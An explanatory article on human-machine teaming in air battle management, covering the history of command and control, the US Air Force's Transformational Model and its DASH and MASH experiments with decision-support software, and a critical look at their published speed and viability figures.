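# Human-Machine Teaming in Military Battle Management and How Allies Work on It Together

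## What is battle management, and what is a human-machine team?

Battle management means directing forces during a fight by matching tasks to the available aircraft, ships, sensors and weapons, and matching them again when the situation changes. In air forces, a trained specialist called the battle manager does this from a radar aircraft or a ground control centre. In a human-machine team, a person and a machine each do part of one decision task. For example, software might rank the fighters that could reach an intruder, and the battle manager would then pick one, change the plan or reject it.

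Battle management is part of command and control (C2), which is the exercise of authority over forces, together with the people and systems that support it. In *Reclaiming Air Superiority*, Georgulis (2025) writes that C2 supplies the structure of authority, while air battle management is the real-time direction of air operations within the commander's intent. Georgulis, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, traces the job to the Battle of Britain in 1940. In the Royal Air Force's operations rooms, plotters received reports from radar, radio and human observers, updated aircraft positions on a large map, and tracked each squadron's readiness on a blackboard. Controllers could then send scarce Spitfires and Hurricanes where they were most needed. As in those rooms, battle managers today process information, keep track of available forces, identify aircraft, and direct the fight.

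### One hour over Libya

Militaries later put operations rooms aboard radar aircraft. The best known is the E-3 AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a modified Boeing 707 with a rotating radar on top. Space War's *With 'God's eyeview' on Libya, NATO strikes* (2011) describes an AFP reporter's flight on one in July 2011, during NATO's bombing campaign in Libya.

The controllers on the AWACS surveillance plane sat at three rows of monitors that showed aircraft as blue and yellow dots on a map. The crew of 18, from eight countries, was watching about 40 aircraft: fighters, spy planes, tankers, helicopters and drones. The crew kept the aircraft from colliding, directed jets to tankers that could refuel them and relayed messages between them and the command centre. Some time after midnight, the pilots of two F-16s found a missile launch site near a building in Tripoli and asked permission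 to drop two 500-pound bombs. The crew relayed the request to an operations centre in Italy, where analysts and legal advisers weighed the risk to civilians. About an hour later, a weapons controller on the AWACS told the pilots they could strike. The bombs took 30 seconds to fall, and a US drone filmed the hit.

Armed forces call such a sequence the kill chain. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) lists its steps as finding (noticing something), fixing (establishing exactly where it is), tracking (continuing to watch it), targeting (deciding what to do about it and with what), engaging (attacking) and assessing (checking the result). In the Tripoli strike, the decision took nearly the whole hour.

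A strike can happen much faster if someone has approved the target beforehand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command From the Air* (2003) describes a strike on a suspected hiding place of Saddam Hussein in Baghdad, which planners had already approved as a target. An AWACS passed the order and coordinates to a B-1B bomber, and the site was destroyed twelve minutes later. In both cases, the battle manager passed on permission that someone else had given.

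### Who may order what

Authority to use force is normally divided. US joint doctrine, published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2007, separates the authority to identify, to commit and to engage. One person may declare an unknown aircraft hostile, another may send a fighter towards it, and a third may have the authority to order the shot. All of them are bound by rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fight and within what limits.

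The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), a doctrine manual, puts an area air defence commander in charge of air and missile defence. That commander may delegate the authority to engage to a control and reporting centre, a ground radar and control unit. Where identification is difficult, this centre may be the lowest level with that authority. An AWACS radar aircraft can do many, but not all, of the centre's jobs. Over Libya, the operations centre in Italy made the final decision, or the pilot did if the target was nowhere near civilians.

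A battle manager spends much of the time deciding which aircraft to use, in what order and with how much fuel, and less time deciding whether to shoot. Major Greg Elliott, a US battle manager whom Brown interviewed in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, thinks the most important part of the skill is setting the right priorities.

### Why the load grows

That Libya crew dealt with forty aircraft in a night, nearly all of them friendly. In April 2024 Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fighters Knock Down Drones Headed for Israel* reports that as many as 100 were in the air at once. An Israeli officer who ran a control room that night told Ynetnews that the attackers had timed the launches to arrive together, which made them much harder to stop. Ynetnews' *This is what the IDF control room looked like* reports that over 12 hours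 the Israeli controllers sent out dozens of aircraft, managed the launch of dozens of interceptor missiles and warned the public.

Those numbers already look small. Suorsa's November 2026 article, *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms*, reports that Russia sent almost 1,500 one-way attack drones at Ukraine within 24 hours in May. These drones destroy themselves on their targets. On radar they can look much like flocks of birds, so identifying them takes more effort when there is least time for it. The controllers are under attack too. On March 27, 2026, an Iranian strike on an air base in Saudi Arabia destroyed an American AWACS.

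More staff would not solve this because there are too many possible assignments to compare. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten intruders, one for each, in 3,628,800 ways, and the choice also depends on fuel and on the gap a fighter leaves when it abandons its patrol. A practised battle manager discards most of these pairings at a glance but can compare only a handful of the rest.

Some of the delay comes from review and approval, though, rather than calculation. The hour over Tripoli went to lawyers and analysts weighing a risk to civilians, and a faster planning tool would not have helped them much. The U.S. Air Force manual quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on the same problem in Afghanistan after 2001. Better communications sometimes cut the time from sensor to shooter from hours to minutes, but they also drew distant headquarters into each decision. Target approval slowed, the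 kill chain as a whole got longer, and some moving targets escaped.

### What the software proposes

Many of the tools now on trial produce courses of action (COAs), which are proposed sequences of actions with the assets and timing needed to carry them out. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes an example from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team that leads the service's experiments with these tools. A bomber may have several routes to its target, each with its own risks and each needing a different mix of refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. Software can work out many such plans at once, so that alternatives remain open as the fight develops.

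Effectors are the assets in a plan that produce the intended effect. Missiles, jammers and rescue helicopters are all effectors. The broad term is useful because the best way to deal with an enemy radar may be to jam it for twenty minutes rather than destroy it.

### Software that recommends, and weapons that choose

Public argument about military AI tends to run together three arrangements that differ in who makes the choice to attack.

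In a decision support system, software gathers data and proposes or ranks options, and a person chooses. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which US commands and NATO use to combine military data and to support planning and targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 soldiers of a US Army corps using Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. The two figures come from different settings about two decades apart, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for Maven. The paper's definition of AI decision support also includes automating steps that carry out a decision once a person has approved it, for example by writing and transmitting the order that assigns a target to a unit.

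A supervised weapon can attack without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. An older edition of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons allowed this only to defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for humans to react to, and never with people as the targets. The 2023 edition also allows it to defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

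The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2012 American definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A supervised weapon also fits that definition, but an operator can interrupt it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the American categories are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

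The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" add to the confusion because each is used in two ways. In debates about weapons, a human "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises a machine that attacks by itself unless somebody intervenes. Air Force officers who work on battle management use the same phrases for something milder. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund explains that a human in the loop helps to build the decision, whereas with a human on the loop, the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". A weapons lawyer would still call the second arrangement "in the loop". A statement that the Air Force is moving from "in" to "on" can therefore mean different things, depending on which definitions the speaker is using.

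Some analysts question the distinction between software that advises and a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the reasoning: the US definition is based on what the munition does, but software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and sequences fire across hundreds of platforms is in practice already selecting and engaging targets. This is a good argument about systems in which human approval has become a formality, but it is weaker where a battle manager does reject plans. A definition can't settle which of these a given system resembles, so people have to observe how it is used.

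On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes a more conservative position, arguing that tighter definitions would be enough. It also criticizes the routine use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as if they were interchangeable.

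### An old division of labour

Human-machine teaming in battle management predates modern AI. From 1958 the US Air Force ran SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of very large computers for the air defence of North America. The computers combined radar reports into tracks on a screen and calculated courses for interceptors. Operators pointed a light gun at a track to select it, judged what it was and assigned a weapon.

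In the 1980s the US military fielded two air defence systems that changed the division of work between people and machines: Patriot, on land, and Aegis, on warships. Both used expert systems, which apply rules written down by specialists and which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class as an early form of AI. Once operators switched on the automatic mode, Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming aircraft and missiles without further orders. This automation had risks, and in 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down allied aircraft.

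Battle managers in radar aircraft got far less help. In 2003 an Air Force colonel told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some of their work was still "very manpower-intensive", and that the service had long wanted machines to do more of the processing so that people could concentrate on decisions. More than twenty years later, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney made nearly the same complaint to explain a new round of experiments, ExecutiveGov reported. Finney, who commands the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis (ShOC-N), the Air Force battle laboratory in Nevada that hosts the experiments, said that current C2 systems leave complex decisions "entirely" to the human. That is plainly too strong a claim for missile defence, but it is close to the truth for matching forty aircraft to a changing list of tasks.

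### The American programme names

The experiments belong to a family of US programmes with overlapping names. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort, rather than a single system, to let all its services and allies share information and act on it quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits for Congress, found that after six years the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals.

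The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) is the Air Force's contribution. It grew partly out of a cancelled plan to replace a radar aircraft. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) attributes some of the confusion about ABMS to its being both a concept and an effort to field equipment. The newer name for the connected whole is the Department of the Air Force (DAF) Battle Network. Brown's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* describes it as an integrated "system-of-systems" for better awareness and faster decisions.

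Officials on the ABMS effort came to doubt that better technology alone would help. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, they said industry's demonstrations relied on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works, so commanders using the technology might just make bad decisions sooner. Before buying more software, the officials wanted an exact description of the decisions involved. This led to the Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into 52 decisions.

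## How is the work divided between the operator and the machine?

In the US Air Force's experiments, software works out the possible actions, the assets that could carry them out, and the plans that combine them. The operator checks the results and may change or reject them, then either gives the order or takes the best options to a commander with the authority to give it. The Transformational Model sets the boundaries between these jobs.

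### Fifty-two decisions

The model goes back to January 2022, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, asked a team on the Air Force staff for measurable improvements to C2. Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, who led the team in early 2024, described its work that year in a *Fireside Chat* at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank. The team had found that the services used the same words for very different practices. Colonel Jonathan Zall, a career battle manager, responded by breaking C2 into separate choices that the team could define and measure.

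According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the 52 choices, called subfunctions in the model, fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management, which has 13. For each subfunction, the model lists the information a person needs to make the choice. DefenseScoop had earlier named some of the battle management subfunctions, including parsing orders and plans, helping units to coordinate, and improving understanding of the situation.

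The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helps to run the DASH experiments, derives the 13 decisions from five assumptions about war. Its *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) lists them: no two things are ever in identical states at once, forces are more concentrated in some places than in others, the situation changes, information is incomplete and uncertain, and missions are difficult while resources are scarce. Without any one of these assumptions, some of the decisions would disappear. For example, a commander with unlimited aircraft over every square mile would never have to choose which one to send. The laboratory says it "deduced" the decisions, which seems too strong. The assumptions explain why somebody must make decisions of this kind, but it is hard to see how they yield exactly 13.

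The model leaves out who makes each choice and with what equipment. Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who in 2024 ran the Air Force office that buys C2 systems, explained at the same event that aircraft and consoles are nouns and the things they do are verbs. He said the model separates the two because the technology changes every 18 to 24 months. Clayton gave the example of a battle manager who pairs a weapon with a target and an intelligence officer who pairs a sensor with the same target. They are making essentially the same decision, so the two specialities can compare their work and perhaps share a tool.

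Separating the decisions from the equipment also lets a force spread the work across units. One unit could look for targets while another, hundreds of miles away, matches weapons to them. In its *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023), the Department of the Air Force asked companies what the model showed about distributing functions this way and gave resilience as one reason for doing so.

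### From a pilot in the sea to a rescue plan

The experiments have focused on three battle management functions, which run in sequence. Suppose a pilot has ejected over the sea and a battle manager has to organise the rescue.

The chain starts with "perceive actionable entity", which sources define differently. DefenseScoop describes it as deciding whether an object of interest should become a target. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) defines it more broadly, as determining which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from targeting to rescue to resupply. Under the narrow definition, a program answers a yes-or-no question with direct legal consequences, while under the broad one it lists all the useful actions that could be taken toward an entity, which may be a friendly pilot. The laboratory used the broad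 definition in the requirements it gave to developers, so that definition is the better guide to what they built.

The software takes in what the force knows about an entity, along with the force's orders and limits, and produces a stream of what the laboratory calls BattleEffects. Each names an entity, a change in its state, the time window for the change, and the limits that apply, such as rules of engagement. For the pilot, the change is from "in the water" to "aboard a helicopter". The window might close after 90 minutes because the water is cold, and one limit might forbid flight through a neutral country's airspace. The software should also flag conflicts between effects, such as when one unit wants to jam a radar that another unit is listening to. The operator checks that the entity is what it appears to be, that the rules allow the action, and that it deserves attention now.

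The next step, "Match effectors", takes in the BattleEffects and a list of effectors with what each can deliver. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (May 2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory asks for the units, platforms or weapon systems that "potentially can and may" achieve the effect, either singly or in ready-made packages. "Can" covers things like range and equipment, and "may" covers permission. The software outputs a set of matches in order of preference and must also expose any uncertainties, gaps and conflicts in it. According to DefenseScoop, the battle manager receives a ranked list of effectors in the area, often with the software's reasons, and chooses from it. One battle manager, Carranza, described the combination as using "both of our knowledge and brains".

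"Generate battle courses of action" turns a match into a plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) describes software that takes the main effect and its effector, finds the other effects needed to support it, and builds a web of events that also determines where every participant ends up afterwards. The rescue helicopter might need a tanker to refuel it, a jammer to blind a coastal radar and two fighters as an escort, each at the right minute, and then a base to land at. The web can contain several routes, and the software rates each for usefulness, cost and risk. Henley notes that other plans of this kind deal with long-range kill chains or with moving aircraft to new bases.

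The operator then picks a plan, edits it or asks for another. Often the operator lacks the authority to order every part of the plan. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Colonel John Ohlund points out that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber effect, so the battle manager's job is to prepare what Ohlund calls a "menu of decisions" for the right commander.

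Matching and planning can overlap, although the Air Force Research Laboratory describes the subfunctions as "distinct and orthogonal". Matching software that offers a ready-made package of helicopter, tanker and escort has already done some of the planning. The laboratory's July *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) also introduces course-of-action generation with the sentence that had described matching in May, before it gives the real definition. This looks like a copying error, but a developer who took the sentence literally would build the wrong tool.

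A fourth function, "posture and sustain assets", was due to follow in July 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) asked for software for this function, including tools to find gaps, evaluate trade-offs and assess an enemy's counter-moves. A photo caption from the event, in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, mentions only tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action.

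### Stages and levels of automation

Researchers had a general way to describe such arrangements long before the Air Force built its model. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Satellite navigation in a car, for example, automates the first two stages almost completely. It may suggest three routes at the selection stage, and the driver still steers.

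The paper uses a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person.

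"Perceive actionable entity" is mostly analysis, although the word "desirable" makes it partly selection. "Match effectors" involves both. Estimating how quickly a helicopter could reach the pilot is analysis, while ranking that helicopter above another is selection, at level 3 or 4. "Generate battle courses of action" is nearly all selection, at level 2, 3 or 4 depending on how many plans the operator sees. None of the three functions collects information or carries out an order. Sensors and networks collect the information, and a person gives the order. Software that transmits an order to a unit after a person approves it would be at level 5.

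This framework also clarifies what the Air Force means by "decision support." In its notices, the laboratory uses the term more narrowly than usual, for software that only shares and displays information, and contrasts it with software that assists or automates the decision itself. So when an Air Force officer talks of moving beyond decision support, the change may only be from automating the first two stages to automating part of the third, with a person still making the choice.

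"Human in the loop" describes only the selection and action stages. A battle manager may approve every order by hand and still depend on an almost fully automatic analysis that nobody has checked. Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a design mainly by its effects on people's mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. By those criteria, near-complete automation makes sense for sorting radar tracks, where mistakes are usually easy to correct, but much less sense for choosing targets. They add that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Battle managers learn which plans fail by building them every day. If they only pick from a list, their workload is lighter, but they may slowly lose the ability to spot a bad plan.

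### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose three helicopter crews, each at a different base, could reach the pilot. The software gives each crew a score between 0 and 1 for speed, route safety and spare fuel. It then multiplies each score by a weight, based on how much that quality matters, and adds up the results for each crew. The scores and weights here are invented.

| Crew | Speed | Safety | Spare fuel | Total if speed matters most (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Total if safety matters most (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
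|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.72** | 0.52 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | **0.72** |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Crew A's first total, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72. A comes first when speed matters most and B when safety matters most, while with three equal weights C would lead, also with 0.70. Only the weights differ between these rankings; the helicopters, the sea and the enemy are the same.

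This is why the laboratory wants matching software to produce a "partially ordered set" rather than a simple list. In a partial order, one option ranks above another only if there are good grounds for it, and some pairs stay unranked. The strictest version would rank one crew above another only if it were at least as good on every measure. By that rule, none of the three crews outranks another, because A is the fastest, B the safest and C the best supplied with fuel. To get a single list, somebody has to choose weights, which set how much extra danger to the rescuers a faster rescue is worth. If fuel keeps its weight of 0.2, B ranks first until the weight on speed passes about 0.49, then A does. A battle manager who sees only the final list can't tell how close the chosen weight on speed was to that point.

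The laboratory also asks the software to estimate the probabilities of different orderings. Suppose the threat along B's route is uncertain, and B's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. With the safety-first weights, B beats C only if that score is above roughly 0.77, so B comes first about two times in three and C about one in three. These probabilities are more useful to an operator than "B" alone because they show that C is a serious alternative.

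Then fog closes B's base. A weather officer has taken the call, but nobody has entered the closure into the database, so the software still gives B a total of 0.72 and ranks it first. If the closure were entered, the software would remove B and rank C first with 0.70. The probabilities don't reflect the closure because they cover the danger along the route and assume that the helicopter can take off. An operator who has heard about the fog will cross B out. Otherwise, the operator will order B to launch and learn about the closure from the crew, after several of the pilot's 90 minutes have passed.

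Under the speed-first weights, A would have ranked first with or without the weather report, so the missing report would have done no harm and probably nobody would have noticed. A tool can therefore produce good recommendations for weeks while some of its data is missing.

### How the tools pass data to each other

The MASH experiment of May 2026 joined the three functions. DefenseScoop reports that six company teams and one military team built the tools, and that each simulation used three programs from different teams. One company's matching program therefore had to read BattleEffects from another company's program.

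The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the software that links the tools, which it calls an orchestrator. Each tool connects to the orchestrator through a common application programming interface (API), a fixed set of rules for requesting and returning data. The tools also exchange ontologies, which define the things in the data and how they relate to one another. Without these, one tool might count everything in the tank as "available fuel" while another leaves out the reserve. In the rescue case, the orchestrator would take the BattleEffect for the pilot from the first tool, pass it to the matching tool, pass the ranked crews to the planning tool and put the resulting plans on the operator's screen.

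Because the government owns the orchestrator, the Air Force can replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Kevin McFarland, a project manager at the laboratory, as saying that this arrangement frees the service from "a single vendor's closed architecture". Operators see the same screen whichever company's program is running, which makes the system easier to learn but can hide which program is in use. An operator who has found that one company's matching tool handles weather badly needs to know when that tool is running.

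An early error can affect every later step. Suppose the first tool misreads the water temperature and estimates that the pilot can survive for three hours instead of 90 minutes. The matching tool then gives little weight to speed and ranks B first instead of the fastest crew. The planning tool adds a tanker and an escort, and its plan reaches the pilot after two hours, which is 30 minutes too late. Both later tools worked correctly on the data they received. A common format lets every program read the survival estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

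Omissions are harder for the operator to catch than wrong answers. If the first tool never lists the pilot, the later tools have nothing to rank or plan, and the operator sees nothing to correct. This is presumably why the laboratory's list of questions for the DASH sprints begins with how many decision opportunities the human-machine team recognises and how many it misses.

If three tools work in sequence and each independently produces a sound result 95 percent of the time, the whole chain is sound 86 percent of the time, assuming nobody corrects errors along the way. At 90 percent each, the figure falls to 73 percent. A real chain could do better if a person catches mistakes between steps, or worse if a tool handles unusual inputs badly. A battle manager could review each function's output before the next one starts, but that loses some of the speed. Reviewing only the finished plans is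 faster, but a wrong time window is harder to spot once a tanker schedule has been built on it.

Cropsey argued that modern war has become too complex for anyone to predict what a given input will lead to, so engineers have to "thin slice" the problem until each piece is small enough for a person to solve. This makes each tool easier to test, but the tools interact once the orchestrator joins them. Tests of single functions, like the first three DASH sprints, can't reveal those interactions.

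### Do people keep the moral and creative work?

Zall told DefenseScoop that he wanted AI to do most of the computation so that people would have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. Brown describes the same division, with machines handling routine and data-heavy tasks and people making the final decisions that involve moral judgement, strategy and context. This matches how the three functions work in terms of who gives the order, but it is less convincing as an account of who makes the value judgements.

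Many of those judgements are built into the computation. The first function depends on a definition of "desirable", and the planning function needs numerical values for usefulness and risk. In the rescue case, the weights on speed and safety determine how much danger the crew should face for the pilot's sake, which is a moral question. If a developer sets those weights as defaults, the developer has answered that question before the fight begins. The battle manager can still overrule the list, but only after noticing a problem with it.

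Software can check some kinds of permission more easily than others. It can easily check a route against the border of a neutral country, but it can't so easily check whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, because there are no agreed units for comparing the two. The rules can also change during a fight, as the rules of engagement did in the scenarios for the July 2026 sprint. A tool that still used the old rules would have kept proposing forbidden actions in the same format as allowed ones.

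Commanders could make more of the moral decisions themselves by making them in advance. A commander might set the weights before an operation, or order that no rescue crew fly a route with a safety score below 0.5. That limit would exclude crew A whatever the weights were. It would also be traceable to a named commander, unlike a default setting in a company's code.

The software's supporters have a good argument that it can make planning more creative. A battle manager who has spent ten years with fighters may never think of jamming a radar from orbit. Zall expects the tools to counteract such habits by offering "a rich set of options", and Ohlund wants computers to go through every possible combination of effects. But in its 2024 notice the laboratory asks for a web of all possible courses of action, and in its July 2025 notice it expects more of them than people could work through by hand.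 An operator facing that many plans has to rely on the software to decide which ones to show. The most inventive answer may also be missing from the web. A fishing boat two miles from the pilot could be the best rescuer available, but no program will propose it unless somebody has listed fishing boats as effectors.

An early sign from MASH is that operators used the time they saved to complete more taskings rather than to think longer about each one. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager who took part, told Henley that the tool let his team finish five or six taskings in the time that one had taken. If so, they spent about ten minutes on each one instead of 50 minutes or an hour. That is plainly the right use of the time in a crisis with six pilots in the water, but it still means less human thought per decision, and one officer's impression can't show whether the quality of that thought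 held up.

The tools are also taking on more work that requires judgement. Ohlund says future experiments will present problems with no perfect answer, where operators must weigh trade-offs. In July 2026, the laboratory wanted software to handle several tasks, including evaluating trade-offs.

### Fewer people in the headquarters

If software does more of the computing, a headquarters may need fewer people. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) write that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, supply figures and unit reports that bear on a decision. Each section of the staff holds part of the picture and passes on its judgement. The basic unit of this work is the running estimate, a section's continuously updated assessment of its own subject, such as fuel or enemy movements. Richards and Arrington argue that AI can now do much of this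 work. They point to Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets.

Smaller staffs with more expertise per officer could disperse more easily and would emit fewer of the signals that help an enemy find a headquarters. But Richards and Arrington warn that spare people help a headquarters survive, because somebody else must be able to carry on when an enemy cuts a network link or a section loses its chief in the middle of a crisis. A staff that has shrunk too far has "single points of failure". They recommend shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it.

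That line may be hard to draw in practice. The weather officer who knew about the fog works in the part that produces information, and is the sort of person a reorganisation would remove. People who assemble information by hand also catch errors in it, though their job descriptions rarely mention this. Some of the work also passes to someone else instead of disappearing. Richards and Arrington note that before the best tool in the 2025 course-of-action experiment could run, its vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material. In a real headquarters, somebody has to do that during the fight.

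Clayton expected demand for battle managers to rise. He described a Pacific conflict in which American forces might operate from 69 scattered sites and lose their main and backup communications, so each site would need people who could make battle management decisions on their own. The two forecasts are compatible, since a force can have smaller staffs in many more places. But each small team would then be the only check on its software, and it would have the least outside help when communications were down and the software's data were most out of date.

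Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try the smaller staff at one headquarters first. A useful trial would cut the network for a day and take away a section chief, because a small staff can cope more easily when everything is working.

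## What did the Nellis experiments find, and how much do they prove?

The US Air Force has run five experiments with AI battle management tools at ShOC-N since April 2025: three DASH sprints that year, MASH in May 2026 and another DASH in July 2026. Wherever the organisers published figures, the software produced options many times faster than people did. The evidence that the options were also better comes mainly from DASH 3, where 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human crews' plans. The conditions favoured the software, so that gap probably overstates its advantage.

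### How a sprint works

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the experiments run. Battle managers first work through a simulated fight with the tools they use at their home stations, which gives the organisers a baseline. Developers watch, then spend two weeks writing software for the function under test. They try the software in repeated simulations similar to the first, and the battle managers tell them what is wrong with it. The organisers then compare performance with and without the software.

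Because the baseline comes first, practice may account for some of the improvement. By the time the crews use the finished software, they have spent many more hours with the simulator and that kind of problem. In DASH 1 the second scenario was similar but not identical to the first, so crews couldn't repeat their old answers, but they could still have got better at the task. Another run without the software at the end of the two weeks would show how much practice had helped, but the published accounts don't mention one.

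| Event | Function | Software teams | Comparison | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | 5 | The crews' earlier run without the software | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match effectors | 7 | Human-only performance | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; one tool about 70% viable |
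| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | 7 | Human planning | Best tool 97% viable in under a minute; people 48% in about 19 minutes |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three, joined | 7 | One operator's recollection of the week before | Five or six taskings in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Posture and sustain assets (as planned) | Not published | Runs with and without company software | No speed or viability figures |

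SIGNAL Media reports that DASH 2 took place in September 2025 and DASH 3 in December, but dated Air Force photographs show DASH 2 under way in July and DASH 3 in September.

### DASH 1: more answers at a similar error rate

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force's experiment team at the time, gave Henley three results from an initial analysis. The human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people had on their own, and it generated three times as many valid solutions. The solutions ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The title wrongly attributes the speed to the Transformational Model, which is a list of decisions, when it came from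 software that the five teams wrote.

Only the first of Cannon's numbers measures people and software working together. The other two measure the software's output. If the software answered more than twice as many dilemmas and produced three times as many valid solutions, it produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per dilemma. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more dilemmas. This is useful because the worst failure in a busy fight may be leaving a dilemma unanswered.

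Cannon also said that machine errors were "on par with human error", a good result for software coded in about a week. The Air Force has not published an error rate for either the people or the machines. If the rates were equal, a tool that produced three times as many valid answers also produced about three times as many wrong ones, which someone had to find.

### DASH 2: sixteen times faster, or 400?

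DASH 2 tested software that matches weapons and other effectors to a task. A reporter watched part of the experiment for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The scenario was a generic fight between two sides, and the available effectors included aircraft, Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, said the software made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" and produced thirty times as many solutions.

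Two months later, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the speed-up at about 400-fold, using figures from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the same team. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

Those figures give two different ratios. The people took 16 minutes, or 960 seconds, and the software took 8 seconds, so it finished its batch 120 times faster. Its batch was also larger. The software made 1.25 plans a second (10 ÷ 8), while the people made one every 320 seconds, so its rate was 400 times theirs (1.25 × 320).

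| Speed-up | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | (10 plans ÷ 8 s) ÷ (3 plans ÷ 960 s) | Plans produced per second |
| 120 | 960 s ÷ 8 s | Time to finish a batch of any size |
| 16 | None published | Possibly the time until a person has chosen |

The 400-fold figure is the least useful of these to a commander, who needs one good plan soon, not 1.25 plans a second. The 120-fold figure is more relevant, but it too covers only the time until the computer finishes, before anybody has read the plans.

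Ohlund's figure may include the time a person takes to read the software's list and choose from it. A sixteen-fold cut from 16 minutes leaves one minute, which would allow eight seconds for the software and 52 for the person. That would make sixteen the best of the three numbers, but this explanation is a guess. Ohlund may instead have averaged all seven teams while General Claude quoted a fast one, or somebody may have turned "sixteen minutes" into "sixteen-fold". The 16-minute baseline is also uncertain, because Carranza, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without the software.

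The counts are also inconsistent. Ten plans against three is just over three times as many, far short of thirty times. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in a one-hour run, while the rate General Claude gave for people works out to about 11 an hour, a ratio of more than 500. The most likely explanation is that the speakers were counting different things. General Claude spoke of courses of action, although DASH 2 tested matching, and a "solution" may be no more than one weapon paired with one target. In every account the software was much faster, but none supports a precise multiple.

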